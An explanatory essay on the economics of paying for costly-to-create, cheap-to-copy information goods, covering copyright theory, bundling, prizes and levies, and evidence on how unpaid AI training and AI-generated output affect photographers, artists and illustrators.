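# Paying for information that is costly to create and almost free to reuse, and compensating creators for AI training

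## Why is information costly to create and almost free to reuse?

Information goods are products that people value for their content, such as books, photographs, news reports, songs and software. Unlike most goods, they can cost a lot to create but very little to copy. An author may spend two years on a novel, and a newspaper may keep a reporter on one story for months, but a digital copy of either work costs almost nothing. Economists have long argued about how to pay for such goods. The best-known answer is copyright, which gives creators a temporary exclusive right over copying.

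Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reopened the argument. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, most of which they gathered from the web without paying. One copy of a book can then help a model answer questions from millions of people who never buy the book. Authors, publishers and AI companies disagree about whether developers should pay, and those who favor payment must still choose among very different forms of it.

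### Costs, copies and exclusion

The first-copy cost of a work is the fixed cost of creating it, which does not depend on how many people later use it. The marginal cost is the cost of one more user or use. Most of the cost of a sandwich is marginal, while nearly all of the cost of an online article is first-copy cost.

Information is also nonrival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. It is hard to make excludable, meaning that a seller cannot easily stop people who do not pay from using it. A printed book is excludable because a reader needs the physical object, but its text is much less so because anyone with one copy can make more.

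Lutes (2025) explains in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* how copying affects prices. Someone who copies a work avoids the first-copy cost. If the law lets anyone copy and sell the work, competition among copiers pushes the price down to their marginal cost, which is effectively zero for digital publication. The original creator has to match that price and may never recover the cost of creating the work. The harm depends on how quickly copies appear, since a creator who makes most sales before then can still profit.

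### Arrow's dilemma

In a classic treatment of the problem, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) asked whether competitive markets would put the right amount of effort into invention, which he defined broadly as the production of knowledge. He argued that once information exists, everyone who can benefit from it should have it for no more than the cost of transmitting it. A higher price turns away people whose use would have cost society nothing. But a price of zero gives nobody a financial reason to produce the information. Patents and similar property rights supply that reason, but they also lead to underuse, because the more successfully an owner charges for information, the less other people use it.

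So the same price both rations use and rewards creation, and the right price for rationing use is zero. Arrow concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies should finance much research, and other economists have proposed prizes and subsidies for similar purposes.

He also found problems for both sellers and buyers. Without legal protection, the first buyer can copy the information and undercut the seller. Legal protection helps only in part, because people reveal information by using it and because nobody can clearly separate one item of information from similar ones. The buyer cannot judge what the information is worth before having it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Buyers therefore rely on the average value of similar information in the past, so they pay too much for some items and don't buy others that they should.

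Information is also used to create more information. Inventors build on earlier inventions, and novelists and songwriters build on earlier novels and songs. A high price for existing works therefore increases the income of the people who created them, but also raises costs for future creators who build on them.

### A worked example

Suppose a book costs $40,000 to write, extra copies cost nothing, and 10,000 readers value the book at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $20. At a price of $10, the 5,000 readers who value the book at more than $10 buy it. The author earns $50,000, $10,000 more than the book cost to write.

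Consumer surplus is what users would have been willing to pay, minus what they pay. The buyers value the book at $15 on average and pay $10, so their surplus is $5 each, or $25,000 in all. The other 5,000 readers value the book at $5 on average and go without it, though serving them would have cost nothing. Their lost $25,000 is the deadweight loss, which is the value lost when a price keeps out people who would have paid more than the marginal cost.

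If the author gives the book away, all 10,000 people read it and get $100,000 of value in total. Subtracting the $40,000 cost of writing leaves $60,000 of net value, compared with $35,000 when the price is $10. But the author loses $40,000. An author who expects that loss won't write the book unless something other than sales makes the work worthwhile, and if the book is never written, the net value is zero.

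| Price | Readers | Author's revenue | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss | Net value after writing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| about $5.53 | about 7,240 | $40,000 | about $52,400 | about $7,600 | about $52,400 |
| $0 | 10,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The middle row shows the lowest price at which the author breaks even. That price removes more than two thirds of the deadweight loss and still covers the cost of the book. Lutes makes the general point that some power to charge above marginal cost lets creators recover their fixed costs, but any more power than that is inefficient. These costs have to include whatever the author could have earned by doing something else.

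If the first copy of the book cost $60,000, the book would still be worth writing, since readers value it at $100,000, but no single price would bring in more than $50,000. *Pricing Electronic Journals* (Varian, 1996) gives a smaller example. A document costs $7 to produce, and one reader would pay $5 for it and another $3. A price of $3 raises $6 and a price of $5 raises $5, so neither covers the cost, although the two readers together value the document at $8. Varian's solution was to charge them different prices, say $4.50 and $2.50, as publishers do when they sell a hardback first and a paperback later.

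Real authors do not know in advance how much readers will value their work, and many people write for reputation or pleasure and would accept less than the full cost of writing. These facts change the amounts involved, but the conflict between access and payment remains.

### How a language model uses works

An AI developer uses a book differently from a reader. The developer first copies it into a corpus, the collection of text used for training. The corpus draws on web pages, downloads of whole sites such as Wikipedia, licensed archives and sometimes pirated books, all of which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists among the usual sources. Engineers filter out junk, remove clutter such as "next" buttons, and often weight their preferred sources so that these appear more often.

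Software then converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. During training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in a text. The training software then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next more likely. The works used in this process are the training data.

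The Copyright Office illustrates training with a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on that line makes "people" a little more likely after "There are few". Training on a sentence from a Lemony Snicket children's novel that starts "There are few sights sadder" adjusts some of the same parameters to make "sights" more likely. After trillions of such adjustments, the parameters reflect patterns from the whole corpus, and in general nobody can identify the ones that came from Austen. But models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, and one study that the Office cites found that GPT-J, an early open model, had memorised at least 1 percent of a training set of more than 200 million documents.

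After training, the model's parameters are fixed. It answers a question by generating one token at a time from those parameters and the user's prompt, without looking anything up in the original books. The AI company pays for the computing power each answer uses, but using the author's work costs no more in the millionth answer than in the first.

Retrieval means fetching a document when a user asks a question, so that the model can use it in its answer even if the document was never in the training data. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, a user asks the chatbot Claude which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys. The model generates search queries, and the surrounding software sends them to a search engine and pulls the full text of the top results, including articles from CBS and *Billboard*. The model then generates its answer with those articles in its prompt.

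The Emmys example also shows why the age of a work matters. Economists distinguish the stock of existing works from the flow of new works added in each period. Training draws mainly on the stock at the time of the training run. A question about last night's awards depends on the flow, because somebody has to attend the ceremony and write the report. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, argues that policy should aim to sustain the flow and should not pay for the stock for its own sake. This follows Arrow's logic, since no payment today can cause someone to have written a book in 1995, and charging for that book only restricts its use. In practice, the two are harder to separate, because authors who see developers take their old books for nothing may expect the same treatment for their next one.

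### What counts as one use

A royalty is a payment that rises with use or revenue, and a royalty per use needs a unit to count. Retrieval software can record each document it fetches, so each fetch can serve as the unit. Several units are possible for training, but all are awkward.

Charging per copy is the most literal choice. Three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in the federal district court for northern California. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the judge, William Alsup, described four main kinds of copy for every book used in training. Anthropic made a working copy for the training set, then a cleaned copy, then a tokenised copy that it copied repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs also contended, and the judge assumed, that the finished model contained a compressed copy. Anthropic admitted that even estimating the number of copies would be impractical.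 A fee per copy would also depend on incidental engineering choices, because a company that cleaned its files in two steps would owe more than a company that cleaned them in one.

A fee per trained model is hard to apply because developers build on earlier training. According to the Copyright Office, training is "rarely a single event". Apple trained its models in several stages on different mixtures of text. Meta published the parameters of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own products. If Meta's corpus contained a novel, it is unclear whether the novel was used once, by Meta, or three times, by all three companies.

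An AI company can easily count the answers its model gives, but every work in the corpus affected the parameters behind all of them, so the count doesn't show what a particular book contributed. Judge Alsup, who held that the training was lawful, compared it with human reading. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* quotes him as writing that it "would be unthinkable" to make people pay each time they read a book, recall it or draw on it. As economics, the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because AI companies already meter the answers they sell, while nobody can meter a person's memory.

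### What it would cost to write a training corpus

Another approach starts from the labour behind the text, regardless of how the text is used. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the replacement cost of the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, which is what developers would have to pay people to write that data from scratch.

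Most developers disclose how much text they trained on but not which text, so Kandpal and Raffel priced every word the same. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a word costs about a fifth of a cent, a 70,000-word novel about $150, and a trillion words about $2.1 billion.

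Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with estimates of what each training run cost in hardware and energy, including staff salaries for some models. The text cost more than the training for every model they studied, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though this ratio also rises when a company finds a cheaper way to train, even if nothing changes for writers. By their estimate, the text in several recent training sets cost more than $10 billion. They also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten developers and found that it exceeded revenue for three of them.

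The study's estimate was meant to be low, and for careful writing it surely is. Its method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, close to 400 times as much. The study is convincing as a measure of the human effort behind a model, because even at typists' wages, writing the training text would cost far more than the computing used to train it.

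The text would not necessarily sell for that price. A buyer pays at most what a work adds to the product, and less if something cheaper will do. Corpora grew so large partly because text was free, as Kandpal and Raffel observe, and a developer facing a $10 billion bill would buy less of it. As substitutes, the two researchers point to collections of public-domain and openly licensed text that already run to trillions of words, and to research showing that developers can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. Market value can also exceed $150 a novel. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic prized well-written books and that without them it would have had to spend more on staff writers, among other things. Anthropic bought millions of print books, many second-hand, and scanned them. Arrow's puzzle about the buyer arose here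 too, since the company already had the copies when it trained models on different selections of books to measure their effect.

Replacement cost is also a poor fit for a nonrival good. The 64 estimates count the cost of writing the text again for each model, although many developers train on the same web pages, which people wrote only once. Adding the estimates together would count the same hours of work many times.

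Kandpal and Raffel go further and describe the sums as a liability and a debt. But a debt requires an obligation, and the law on training is unsettled. Dozens of lawsuits were pending in the United States when the Copyright Office reported in May 2025. They concede that some people see no moral obligation either, just as an engineer who learns a programming trick from a blog post and wins a promotion with it owes the blogger nothing. The cost of writing also doesn't show how much remains unpaid. The author in the worked example spent $40,000 and earned $50,000 from readers, so that book has already covered its cost. If chatbot answers had cut the revenue to $30,000, the shortfall would be $10,000, and a bill for the full cost of writing would be four times that amount.

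## How did economists propose to pay for information before AI?

### Exclusive rights

Under copyright, readers cover the cost of creating a work through the price of each copy, and people who value the work at less than that price go without it. Authors and publishers, rather than officials, estimate what a book is worth, and they lose their own money if they guess wrong.

In Landes and Posner's model (*An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, 1989), people create a work only if they expect sales to cover the cost of making the first copy as well as the cost of printing and distribution. Some authors have higher costs than others, so stronger copyright protection leads more of them to create, until the last work created just covers its costs.

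Revenue from successful works also has to cover the losses on failures. If a publisher spends $40,000 on each of five books and only one sells, that book has to bring in $200,000 for the publisher to break even. Without copyright, a rival could wait to see which book sells and copy only that one.

Landes and Posner argued that stronger copyright protection increases the number of works only up to a point, because it also raises costs for authors who build on earlier works. If the law protects plot details and chord progressions, later authors have to buy permission, disguise what they borrow or use only works whose copyright has expired. Very strong protection can therefore reduce the number of works, as well as shutting out readers.

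Authors considering copyright at the start of their careers would want limits on it, since they expect to borrow from others as well as to be borrowed from. Landes and Posner used this point to explain several features of the law. Copyright covers an author's expression but not the underlying ideas. Someone who writes the same sentence as another author by coincidence doesn't infringe, because no author could read every protected work. Accidental duplication does infringe a patent, but inventors can search the register of earlier patents.

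The length of protection involves a similar trade-off, which William Nordhaus (1969) analysed for patents in *Invention, Growth, and Welfare*. An extra year of protection raises the inventor's expected income and so encourages more research, but it also makes everyone wait longer to use the invention at marginal cost. The best term is the one at which the gain from one more year equals the loss.

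Each later year of copyright adds less to the incentive to create, because money in the distant future is worth little today. Suppose a work earns the same amount every year and the interest rate is 5 percent. The first 14 years then provide about 49 percent of the present value of owning the work forever, and the next 14 years add about 25 percent. Lengthening the term from 75 to 95 years adds about 1.6 percent. Most works earn less as they age, which makes the last years worth even less.

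Legislatures have nevertheless lengthened copyright many times. The first U.S. statute, in 1790, gave 14 years of protection. Congress raised this to 28 years plus a 14-year renewal in 1831, and lengthened the renewal to 28 years in 1909 (Heald 2012). Today the United States and the European Union protect most works for the author's life plus 70 years. Patents normally last 20 years, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. Congress often applied its copyright extensions to existing works too, which restricts their use without paying for anything new.

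### A fixed fee and free use

Economists faced the same pricing problem with railways and bridges. Once a bridge exists, one more crossing costs almost nothing, so a toll needlessly keeps some people from using it. In 1938 Harold Hotelling proposed that such industries charge only the marginal cost and that taxpayers cover the rest. His rule would make digital copies of books free.

Coase (1946), in *The Marginal Cost Controversy*, replied that Hotelling had overlooked another way to charge. Coase imagined customers who live on separate roads leading out of a central market. Suppose a carrier's trip to a customer costs $10 however many goods are on the cart, and the goods cost $1 each. Under Hotelling's rule, the customer pays $1 per item and taxpayers pay the $10. A seller who instead spread the $10 over ten items would have to charge $2 each, and the customer would turn down items worth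 $1.50 that cost only $1 to supply. Coase proposed charging $10 for the delivery and $1 for each item. The customer then buys every item worth more than its $1 marginal cost, and carts go only to customers willing to pay for the trip.

Coase valued this last feature most. If users never have to pay the full cost of anything, the government has to estimate whether they would have paid it, and it never finds out whether it was right. He thought that testing whether users will pay the full cost also improves later decisions, because planners can learn from earlier successes and failures. He also pointed out that Hotelling's rule transfers income from taxpayers to the people who use bridges and railways, and that an income tax discourages work much as a toll discourages crossing a bridge.

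Subscriptions apply Coase's idea to information. A reader pays a newspaper a fixed fee and then reads as many articles as they like at no extra charge. Occasional readers may find the fee too high and not subscribe, so the newspaper has to know roughly what access is worth to different readers.

The case for the fee is also weaker for a newspaper than for Coase's carrier. Each cart serves one customer, who can reasonably pay for it, whereas the cost of an article is common to all its readers and does not rise with one more subscriber. Any fee can therefore turn away someone whom the newspaper could have served at no extra cost. Coase deliberately left common costs out of his analysis, and he ended by asking whether taxpayers or users should bear them. He also concluded that, where a seller can charge only one price per unit, neither Hotelling's rule nor a price that covers average cost is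 clearly better. Wiseman (1957), in *The theory of public utility price*, was even more sceptical. He treated the two-part tariff as the latest repair to a pricing rule that already faced too many theoretical objections.

### Bundles and blanket licences

Sellers of information can also shut out fewer people by selling many works together. Suppose one reader, Ana, values two works at $12 and $4, while another, Ben, values them at $4 and $12. Extra copies cost nothing.

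| Offer | What the readers buy | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 per work | One work each | $24 | $0 | $8 |
| $4 per work | Both works each | $16 | $16 | $0 |
| $16 for both works | Both works each | $32 | $0 | $0 |

Selling the works separately earns at most $24, and each reader goes without a work they value at $4. Selling them as a $16 bundle earns $32, and every reader gets both works. If each work cost $14 to create, separate sales could not cover the $28 total, but the bundle would, with $4 left over.

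The readers in this example have opposite tastes, but Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) showed in *Bundling Information Goods* that large bundles don't require opposite tastes. Someone who values one item in a bundle of thousands highly will value another little, and these differences tend to cancel out when the items are unrelated. People therefore disagree much less about the value of the whole bundle than about that of any single item. A seller who knows the bundle's average value can charge slightly less than that and sell to nearly everyone.

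For books that readers value at anything from $0 to $20, as in the earlier worked example, a seller who charges $10 per book earns an average of $5 per book from each potential reader. With a very large bundle of such books, all unrelated, the seller could earn close to $10 per book. Readers get more books, so the deadweight loss almost disappears, but so does the consumer surplus, because the seller captures nearly all the value.

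Bakos and Brynjolfsson found this pattern on the early web. A site called E-library offered 150 newspapers, 800 magazines, 2,000 works of literature and 18,000 photographs for $59.95 a year, while online shops for computer parts priced every connector and modem separately. This difference makes sense because bundling physical goods means spending money on items the buyer doesn't want. If buyers' values for each item are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, bundling becomes less profitable than selling items separately once the marginal cost of each item reaches about 41 percent of that maximum.

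Bundling also fails when some buyers value everything more than others do. If Ana valued each of two works at $12 and Ben valued each at $4, the best bundle price would be $24. Only Ana would buy the bundle, and the seller would earn no more than by selling the works separately. Bakos and Brynjolfsson suggested offering different bundles or prices to different groups, such as businesses and home users. Cable companies already did something like this, and kept boxing matches out of the bundle because a few viewers would pay a lot for them.

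The same two economists extended the idea in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*. A bundle averages values over many works, a site licence over many users in one organisation, and a subscription over time.

A blanket music licence combines a bundle with Coase's fixed fee. A radio station pays a collective management organisation, which licenses many rightsholders' works together, and may then play any song in the catalogue. The arithmetic is the same as for Ana and Ben if the buyers are a jazz station and a country station and the two works are a jazz catalogue and a country catalogue. Each station gets music it rarely plays along with the music it plays all day. Playing one more song costs it nothing, and it doesn't have to find the songwriter first. Many of these licences also set the fee as a share of the station's revenue, which addresses the problem of buyers who value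 everything more by charging large stations more than small ones.

But the income from a bundle doesn't show how much each work in it is worth. In the original example, the two works are equally valuable and the bundle earns $32. It would also earn $32 if both readers valued the first work at $12 and the second at $4, even though separate sales would then bring in $24 for the first and $8 for the second. Whoever divides the $32 needs other evidence, such as how often people use each work, but the work people use most isn't always the one they would pay most for.

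### Prizes and buyouts

With a prize, taxpayers pay the creator and everyone may use the work for free, but the government has to decide how much to pay.

Government rewards for inventors were once common. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) recount in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* that the British Parliament passed at least eight acts rewarding particular inventions between 1750 and 1825, and gave Edward Jenner £30,000 for his smallpox vaccine. In the 1850s and 1860s, many economists wanted to abolish patents, and the Netherlands did so in 1869. John Stuart Mill defended patents, arguing that a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion" and pays more for a more useful invention.

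Shavell and van Ypersele tested Mill's argument in a model where the inventor knows what demand will be and the government knows only the range of possibilities. For example, a planned book might be equally likely to be worth $20,000 or $100,000 to readers in total, and only the author knows which. The government offers the average, $60,000. Under copyright, an author with evenly spread demand would earn half the total value, either $10,000 or $50,000, and another quarter would be lost because the price would keep some readers from buying the book.

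If the book costs $40,000 to write, the author accepts the prize whether the book is good or poor. Society gains $60,000 from the good book and loses $20,000 on the poor one, an average gain of $20,000. With copyright, the author writes only the good book, and the average gain is $17,500. If the book costs $48,000 to write, copyright does better, with an average gain of $13,500 against $12,000 for the prize. The prize leads to too many poor books, while copyright uses the author's knowledge of the book's quality but shuts out some readers. Shavell and van Ypersele concluded that neither system is better in general.

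They preferred to let creators choose between a prize and an exclusive right. In their model, this always improves on exclusive rights alone, because the government can keep the prize moderate and creators with very valuable works can refuse it. They also suggested basing the prize on the number of copies sold at the low price, which would give the government some of the information it lacks. But Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, pointed out that people could claim fixed rewards for trivial inventions. For example, General Motors could attach a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and credit the metal with the car's sales.

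Kremer proposed that the government buy patents at prices based on auctions. Companies would bid for each patent, and their bids would show what the exclusive right was worth to a private owner. The government would then offer the inventor a multiple of that amount, since private owners capture only part of an invention's value to society. Kremer generally assumed a multiple of two, so the government would offer $2 million for a patent valued at $1 million in the auction. Most purchased patents would become free for everyone to use. The government would sell a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder, so that companies had a reason to bid what they thought each patent was worth. The chief weakness is that an inventor could bribe a bidder to bid too high.

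In 1839, the French government bought the patent for Louis Daguerre's photographic process in return for pensions to Daguerre, his partner and their widows. Within months, publishers had translated Daguerre's manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and chemistry. In 1802, South Carolina agreed to pay Eli Whitney $50,000 for the rights to his cotton gin, but it then stopped paying, sued to recover its money and had him arrested, before a later legislature reversed course. A government can be tempted to pay less than it promised once an inventor has done the work. Authors would face the same risk, and auctions would be a clumsy way to value the huge number of books published each year. Kremer recommended starting with medicines.

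### Levies and public lending payments

Whitney also sold his rights to North Carolina and Tennessee, which agreed to tax cotton gins and pass the money on to him. Governments later used a similar method for home copying. West Germany introduced a levy on recording equipment in 1965, and many countries later charged buyers of blank cassettes and discs. In return, the law let people make private copies without permission. Collective organisations divided the money among rightsholders.

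A levy on blank discs does not exclude anyone from the music, but it also charges people who do not copy music. Someone who stores holiday photographs on a blank disc pays as much as someone who copies an album onto it. Officials also need surveys to estimate how much people copy and whose works they copy, because they cannot learn this from disc sales.

With public lending payments, the government pays authors for library use of their books, and readers borrow for free. Denmark began these payments in 1946, and Britain passed its Public Lending Right Act in 1979. Britain pays authors according to estimated loans, up to a maximum for each author. The authors cannot stop libraries from lending their books. Loans are easier to count than private copies, but the payment for each loan depends on the size of the public fund, not on what the book was worth to the borrower. A government can cut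 the fund even if people read just as much.

### Do creators need copyright at all?

Some economists have doubted that creators need much legal protection. Arnold Plant argued in *The Economic Aspects of Copyright in Books* (1934) that many people would write without copyright, and that publishers could still pay those who wanted money. In the nineteenth-century United States, he noted, foreign authors had no copyright until 1891, yet American publishers paid English authors for early proofs because the first edition could sell many copies before rival editions reached the shops. Michele Boldrin and David Levine made a broader case in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008). They argued that creators can charge a high price for the first copies because copying takes time and equipment, and that exclusive rights mostly protect existing owners from competition and from other people's improvements.

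Landes and Posner had already considered most of these points. They accepted that a head start can be enough for works that sell quickly, that a journal can charge more for a copy that its buyers will photocopy, and that professors earn promotions from books that pay no royalties. But faster and better copying shortens the head start. Charging more for the first copy also stops working if each buyer can make many copies and those copies can themselves be copied. Contracts against copying work only when there are few customers.

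Landes and Posner also expected authors and publishers to adapt wastefully if there were no copyright. Publishers would hide publication dates from copiers, and authors would favour works that were short-lived or hard to copy. Even so, they admitted that it may be hard to tell whether copyright does more good than harm. English publishing had flourished long before the first copyright statute in 1710, though copying made up a larger share of a book's cost then.

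### Evidence from operas and old books

The best historical evidence that copyright increases creation comes from Italian opera. *Copyright and Creativity. Evidence from Italian Opera During the Napoleonic Age* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) uses the timing of Napoleon's conquests as a natural experiment. Lombardy and Venetia came under French control early enough to adopt French copyright law in 1801. The other Italian states that came under French rule after 1804 shared their language and culture, but received the new French civil code, which neither introduced nor removed copyright. Those states had no copyright until the 1820s or later.

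Before 1801, theatres paid composers once for a new opera, and other theatres could then perform it from a stolen or imitated score. That year, a copyright law in Lombardy and Venetia let composers charge for every repeat performance. Giorcelli and Moser collected data on 2,598 operas from eight states between 1770 and 1900. After 1801, Lombardy and Venetia produced 2.2 more new operas a year than expected from the states without copyright, an increase of 157 percent over an earlier average of 1.4.

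Milan and Venice were unusually important centres of opera, and excluding them reduces the increase to 66 percent, which is still large. Output had followed similar trends in the two groups of states before the law changed. The researchers found no sign that composers had simply moved from the other Italian states, although some who had worked abroad came home. Quality also rose, whether they measured it by notable early performances, later productions at the Metropolitan Opera in New York, or recordings and scores still on sale at Amazon in the 2010s. Cities with more theatres gained more from the law, which suggests that copyright helps most where there are already customers to charge.

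The study shows what happened when composers went from no copyright to some copyright, not that more protection would always help. Giorcelli and Moser note that research on music piracy had found no significant effect on the quality of popular music. In their own study, output fell slightly, if it changed at all, when Italian states extended copyright beyond the composer's life plus ten years. In a later summary, *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, they explain that life plus ten already gave a typical opera about 39 years of protection, and that few operas were still popular enough after that for an extension to matter.

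Studies of books show what longer copyright costs readers. Britain's Copyright Act of 1814 doubled protection for books by dead authors, from 14 to 28 years, and gave living authors a smaller proportional increase. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018) compared the two groups in *Dead poets' property* and found that doubling the term was associated with a price increase of roughly 50 percent. But MacGarvie and Moser's study of publishers' contracts, *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, suggests that payments to authors rose after the Act, so at least some of the money from higher prices went to people who could still write more.

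Long copyright terms can also make old books hard to find. Of 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001, according to Li, MacGarvie and Moser's *Dead Poet's Property* (2015), an earlier version of the 1814 study. Lack of demand surely explains much of this, but copyright stops anyone but the owner from testing the demand. Some of these books are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify, so publishers can't get permission to reissue them.

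Economists dispute the size of this loss. Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, studied the 1998 U.S. law that extended copyright by 20 years, including for existing books, and found that copyright greatly reduced the availability of old books and that readers lost much more than copyright owners gained. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, shortening the term by one year would benefit readers by a couple of million dollars a year. But a reply, *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment*, argues that the data undercounted sales of the leading titles and overstated free downloads. With corrected figures, the same model shows that copyright increases total welfare, and the effect on the price of new copies becomes small and statistically insignificant.

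The reply weakens the evidence that readers lost more than owners gained, but it offers no evidence that the extension produced more books, because both calculations concern books that already existed. A defender of the 1998 law would have to rely on the other benefits that CREATe lists for long terms, such as encouraging owners to keep old works in circulation or adapt them into films. Those are reasons to pay publishers and studios for new investment in old books, but they don't require a longer term for every book.

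## Does AI training without payment reduce what people create?

When composers in Lombardy and Venetia gained copyright, they wrote more operas. If the prospect of payment leads people to create more, AI training without payment might lead them to create less, in three ways. Creators may object to developers using their work and stop publishing it, even if they have lost no money. AI output may replace their sales, as when a blogger generates a picture of a lighthouse instead of buying one from a photographer. Or AI answers may divert their audience, as when someone reads a summary of an article above the search results and doesn't visit the newspaper's website, so the newspaper earns no advertising revenue from that reader.

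Payment would affect these three problems differently. A photographer who objects to unpaid use might upload again if developers paid or asked permission. One who loses sales to AI images would still lose them if the developer had licensed every picture in its training data, though payment could make up for the lost income. None of the main studies compares creators whom developers paid with those they didn't, so the evidence on payment itself is indirect.

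### Creators who object

The best evidence on objections comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers give their pictures away. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for training AI systems. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with similar photographers who did not. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Afterwards, the photographers in the dataset uploaded about 40 percent fewer pictures than the others, and more of them left the site altogether. People with more pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly. (The later review that Peukert wrote for the European Parliament gives the overall fall as roughly 20 percent, about half of what the research paper reports.)

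Lost sales are an unlikely explanation. Both groups faced the same competition from AI images, and there was hardly any in 2020, because generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available only in August 2022. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from the business school where one of the researchers works, the fall in uploads grew after that date. Professional photographers reacted more strongly than casual ones. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps pictures out of AI training. The researchers did not ask photographers for their reasons, and those who joined Unsplash+ may have wanted money, control or both.

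Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied how artists on the online art community DeviantArt responded to AI training. In November 2022 DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and, by default, included all the artwork on the site in its training data. Many artists closed their accounts or stopped posting. DeviantArt reversed the default after two days, but the complaints continued. Lin collected the posting histories of about 7,000 artists whose work DeviantArt had featured. Among artists who did not use AI, Lin compared those who make digital art with those who make jewelry, dolls and woodwork, which an image generator threatens much less. Digital artists' monthly posts fell by 21 percent relative to craft artists' posts.

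This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups, such as a general loss of interest in DeviantArt. It cannot by itself separate objections from competition, because digital artists had more reason than woodworkers to worry about both. But most artists on DeviantArt had not complained when Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared a few months earlier. Lin also found that, among 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram, the digital artists had not cut back on Instagram. Competition from AI images would presumably have discouraged them on both sites.

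The Instagram result also suggests that the artists were still making pictures and had only stopped showing them on DeviantArt. The Unsplash photographers did not change their Instagram activity either, so they had neither moved their uploads there nor given up photography. People may have stopped making some pictures that they once made for only one of these sites, and neither study can count those. Still, much of the measured fall looks like less publishing rather than less creation. Other artists lose the chance to learn from the hidden work, and developers lose training data.

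Artists who withdraw from a platform may be hard to win back. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose) found that creators became less active after the Chinese art platform Lofter launched an AI image generator in March 2023. Lin, citing an early version of the study, puts the fall at 40 to 50 percent and says it persisted after Lofter removed the generator. Activity rose when another Chinese platform, Graffiti Kingdom, banned AI-generated artwork, though a conference summary by Fu (2026) limits this finding to the short term. The ban both reassured artists and removed their AI competitors from the site, so the increase doesn't show the effect of artists' objections alone.

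A survey suggests that professional photographers are withdrawing their work too. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports on a January 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a trade body. Members had an average of 9,000 pictures publicly visible on their websites, down from 14,000 a year earlier, and the association attributes the fall to worries about AI companies scraping them. But the survey has no comparison group, and photographers angry about AI may have been more likely to answer it.

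### When AI output competes with human work

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, measured lost sales on one large stock-image marketplace by comparing categories that AI images entered with similar categories that they did not. In December 2022, the marketplace began accepting images that sellers had labelled as AI-generated. For legal reasons, it kept them out of many categories that involve brand names, which served as the comparison group. The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so sellers could not respond by cutting prices.

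| Monthly measure | Change after the marketplace accepted AI images |
|---|---|
| Active artists | up 88 percent, or about 940 |
| Active artists who did not use AI | down about 23 percent, or 230 |
| New images of all kinds | up about 78 percent, or 4,900 |
| New images made without AI | down by about 800 |
| Sales of all images | up 39 percent |

Customers benefited because the variety of images rose by about a third and their average quality rose slightly. But sales of images made without AI fell substantially. The number of images also grew faster than sales, so each image became less likely to sell. This matters because artists on the marketplace earn 33 percent of the net price each time a customer licenses an image. The quality of human work rose among the artists who stayed, which suggests that the artists who left were weaker.

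AI took over some niche categories almost completely, but human artists did better in pictures of people. The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in an image, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that a release is harder to get when the likeness comes from an AI generator.

These results are about competition and would probably be much the same if the developers of the image generators had paid for all their training data. Goldberg and Lam think their findings may support some compensation for the owners of training works, but they did not estimate whether society as a whole gained or lost.

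*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern on Pixiv, an art-sharing site. It compared illustrators with comic artists, whose work is harder to replace because a comic needs the same style from one panel to the next. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who did not rely on AI uploaded significantly less, while comic artists' uploads changed less. Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations. Uploads fell more among illustrators who drew characters from series that attracted many AI images, such as *Pokémon*. A general objection to AI would not explain that difference, so competition probably accounts for at least part of the fall.

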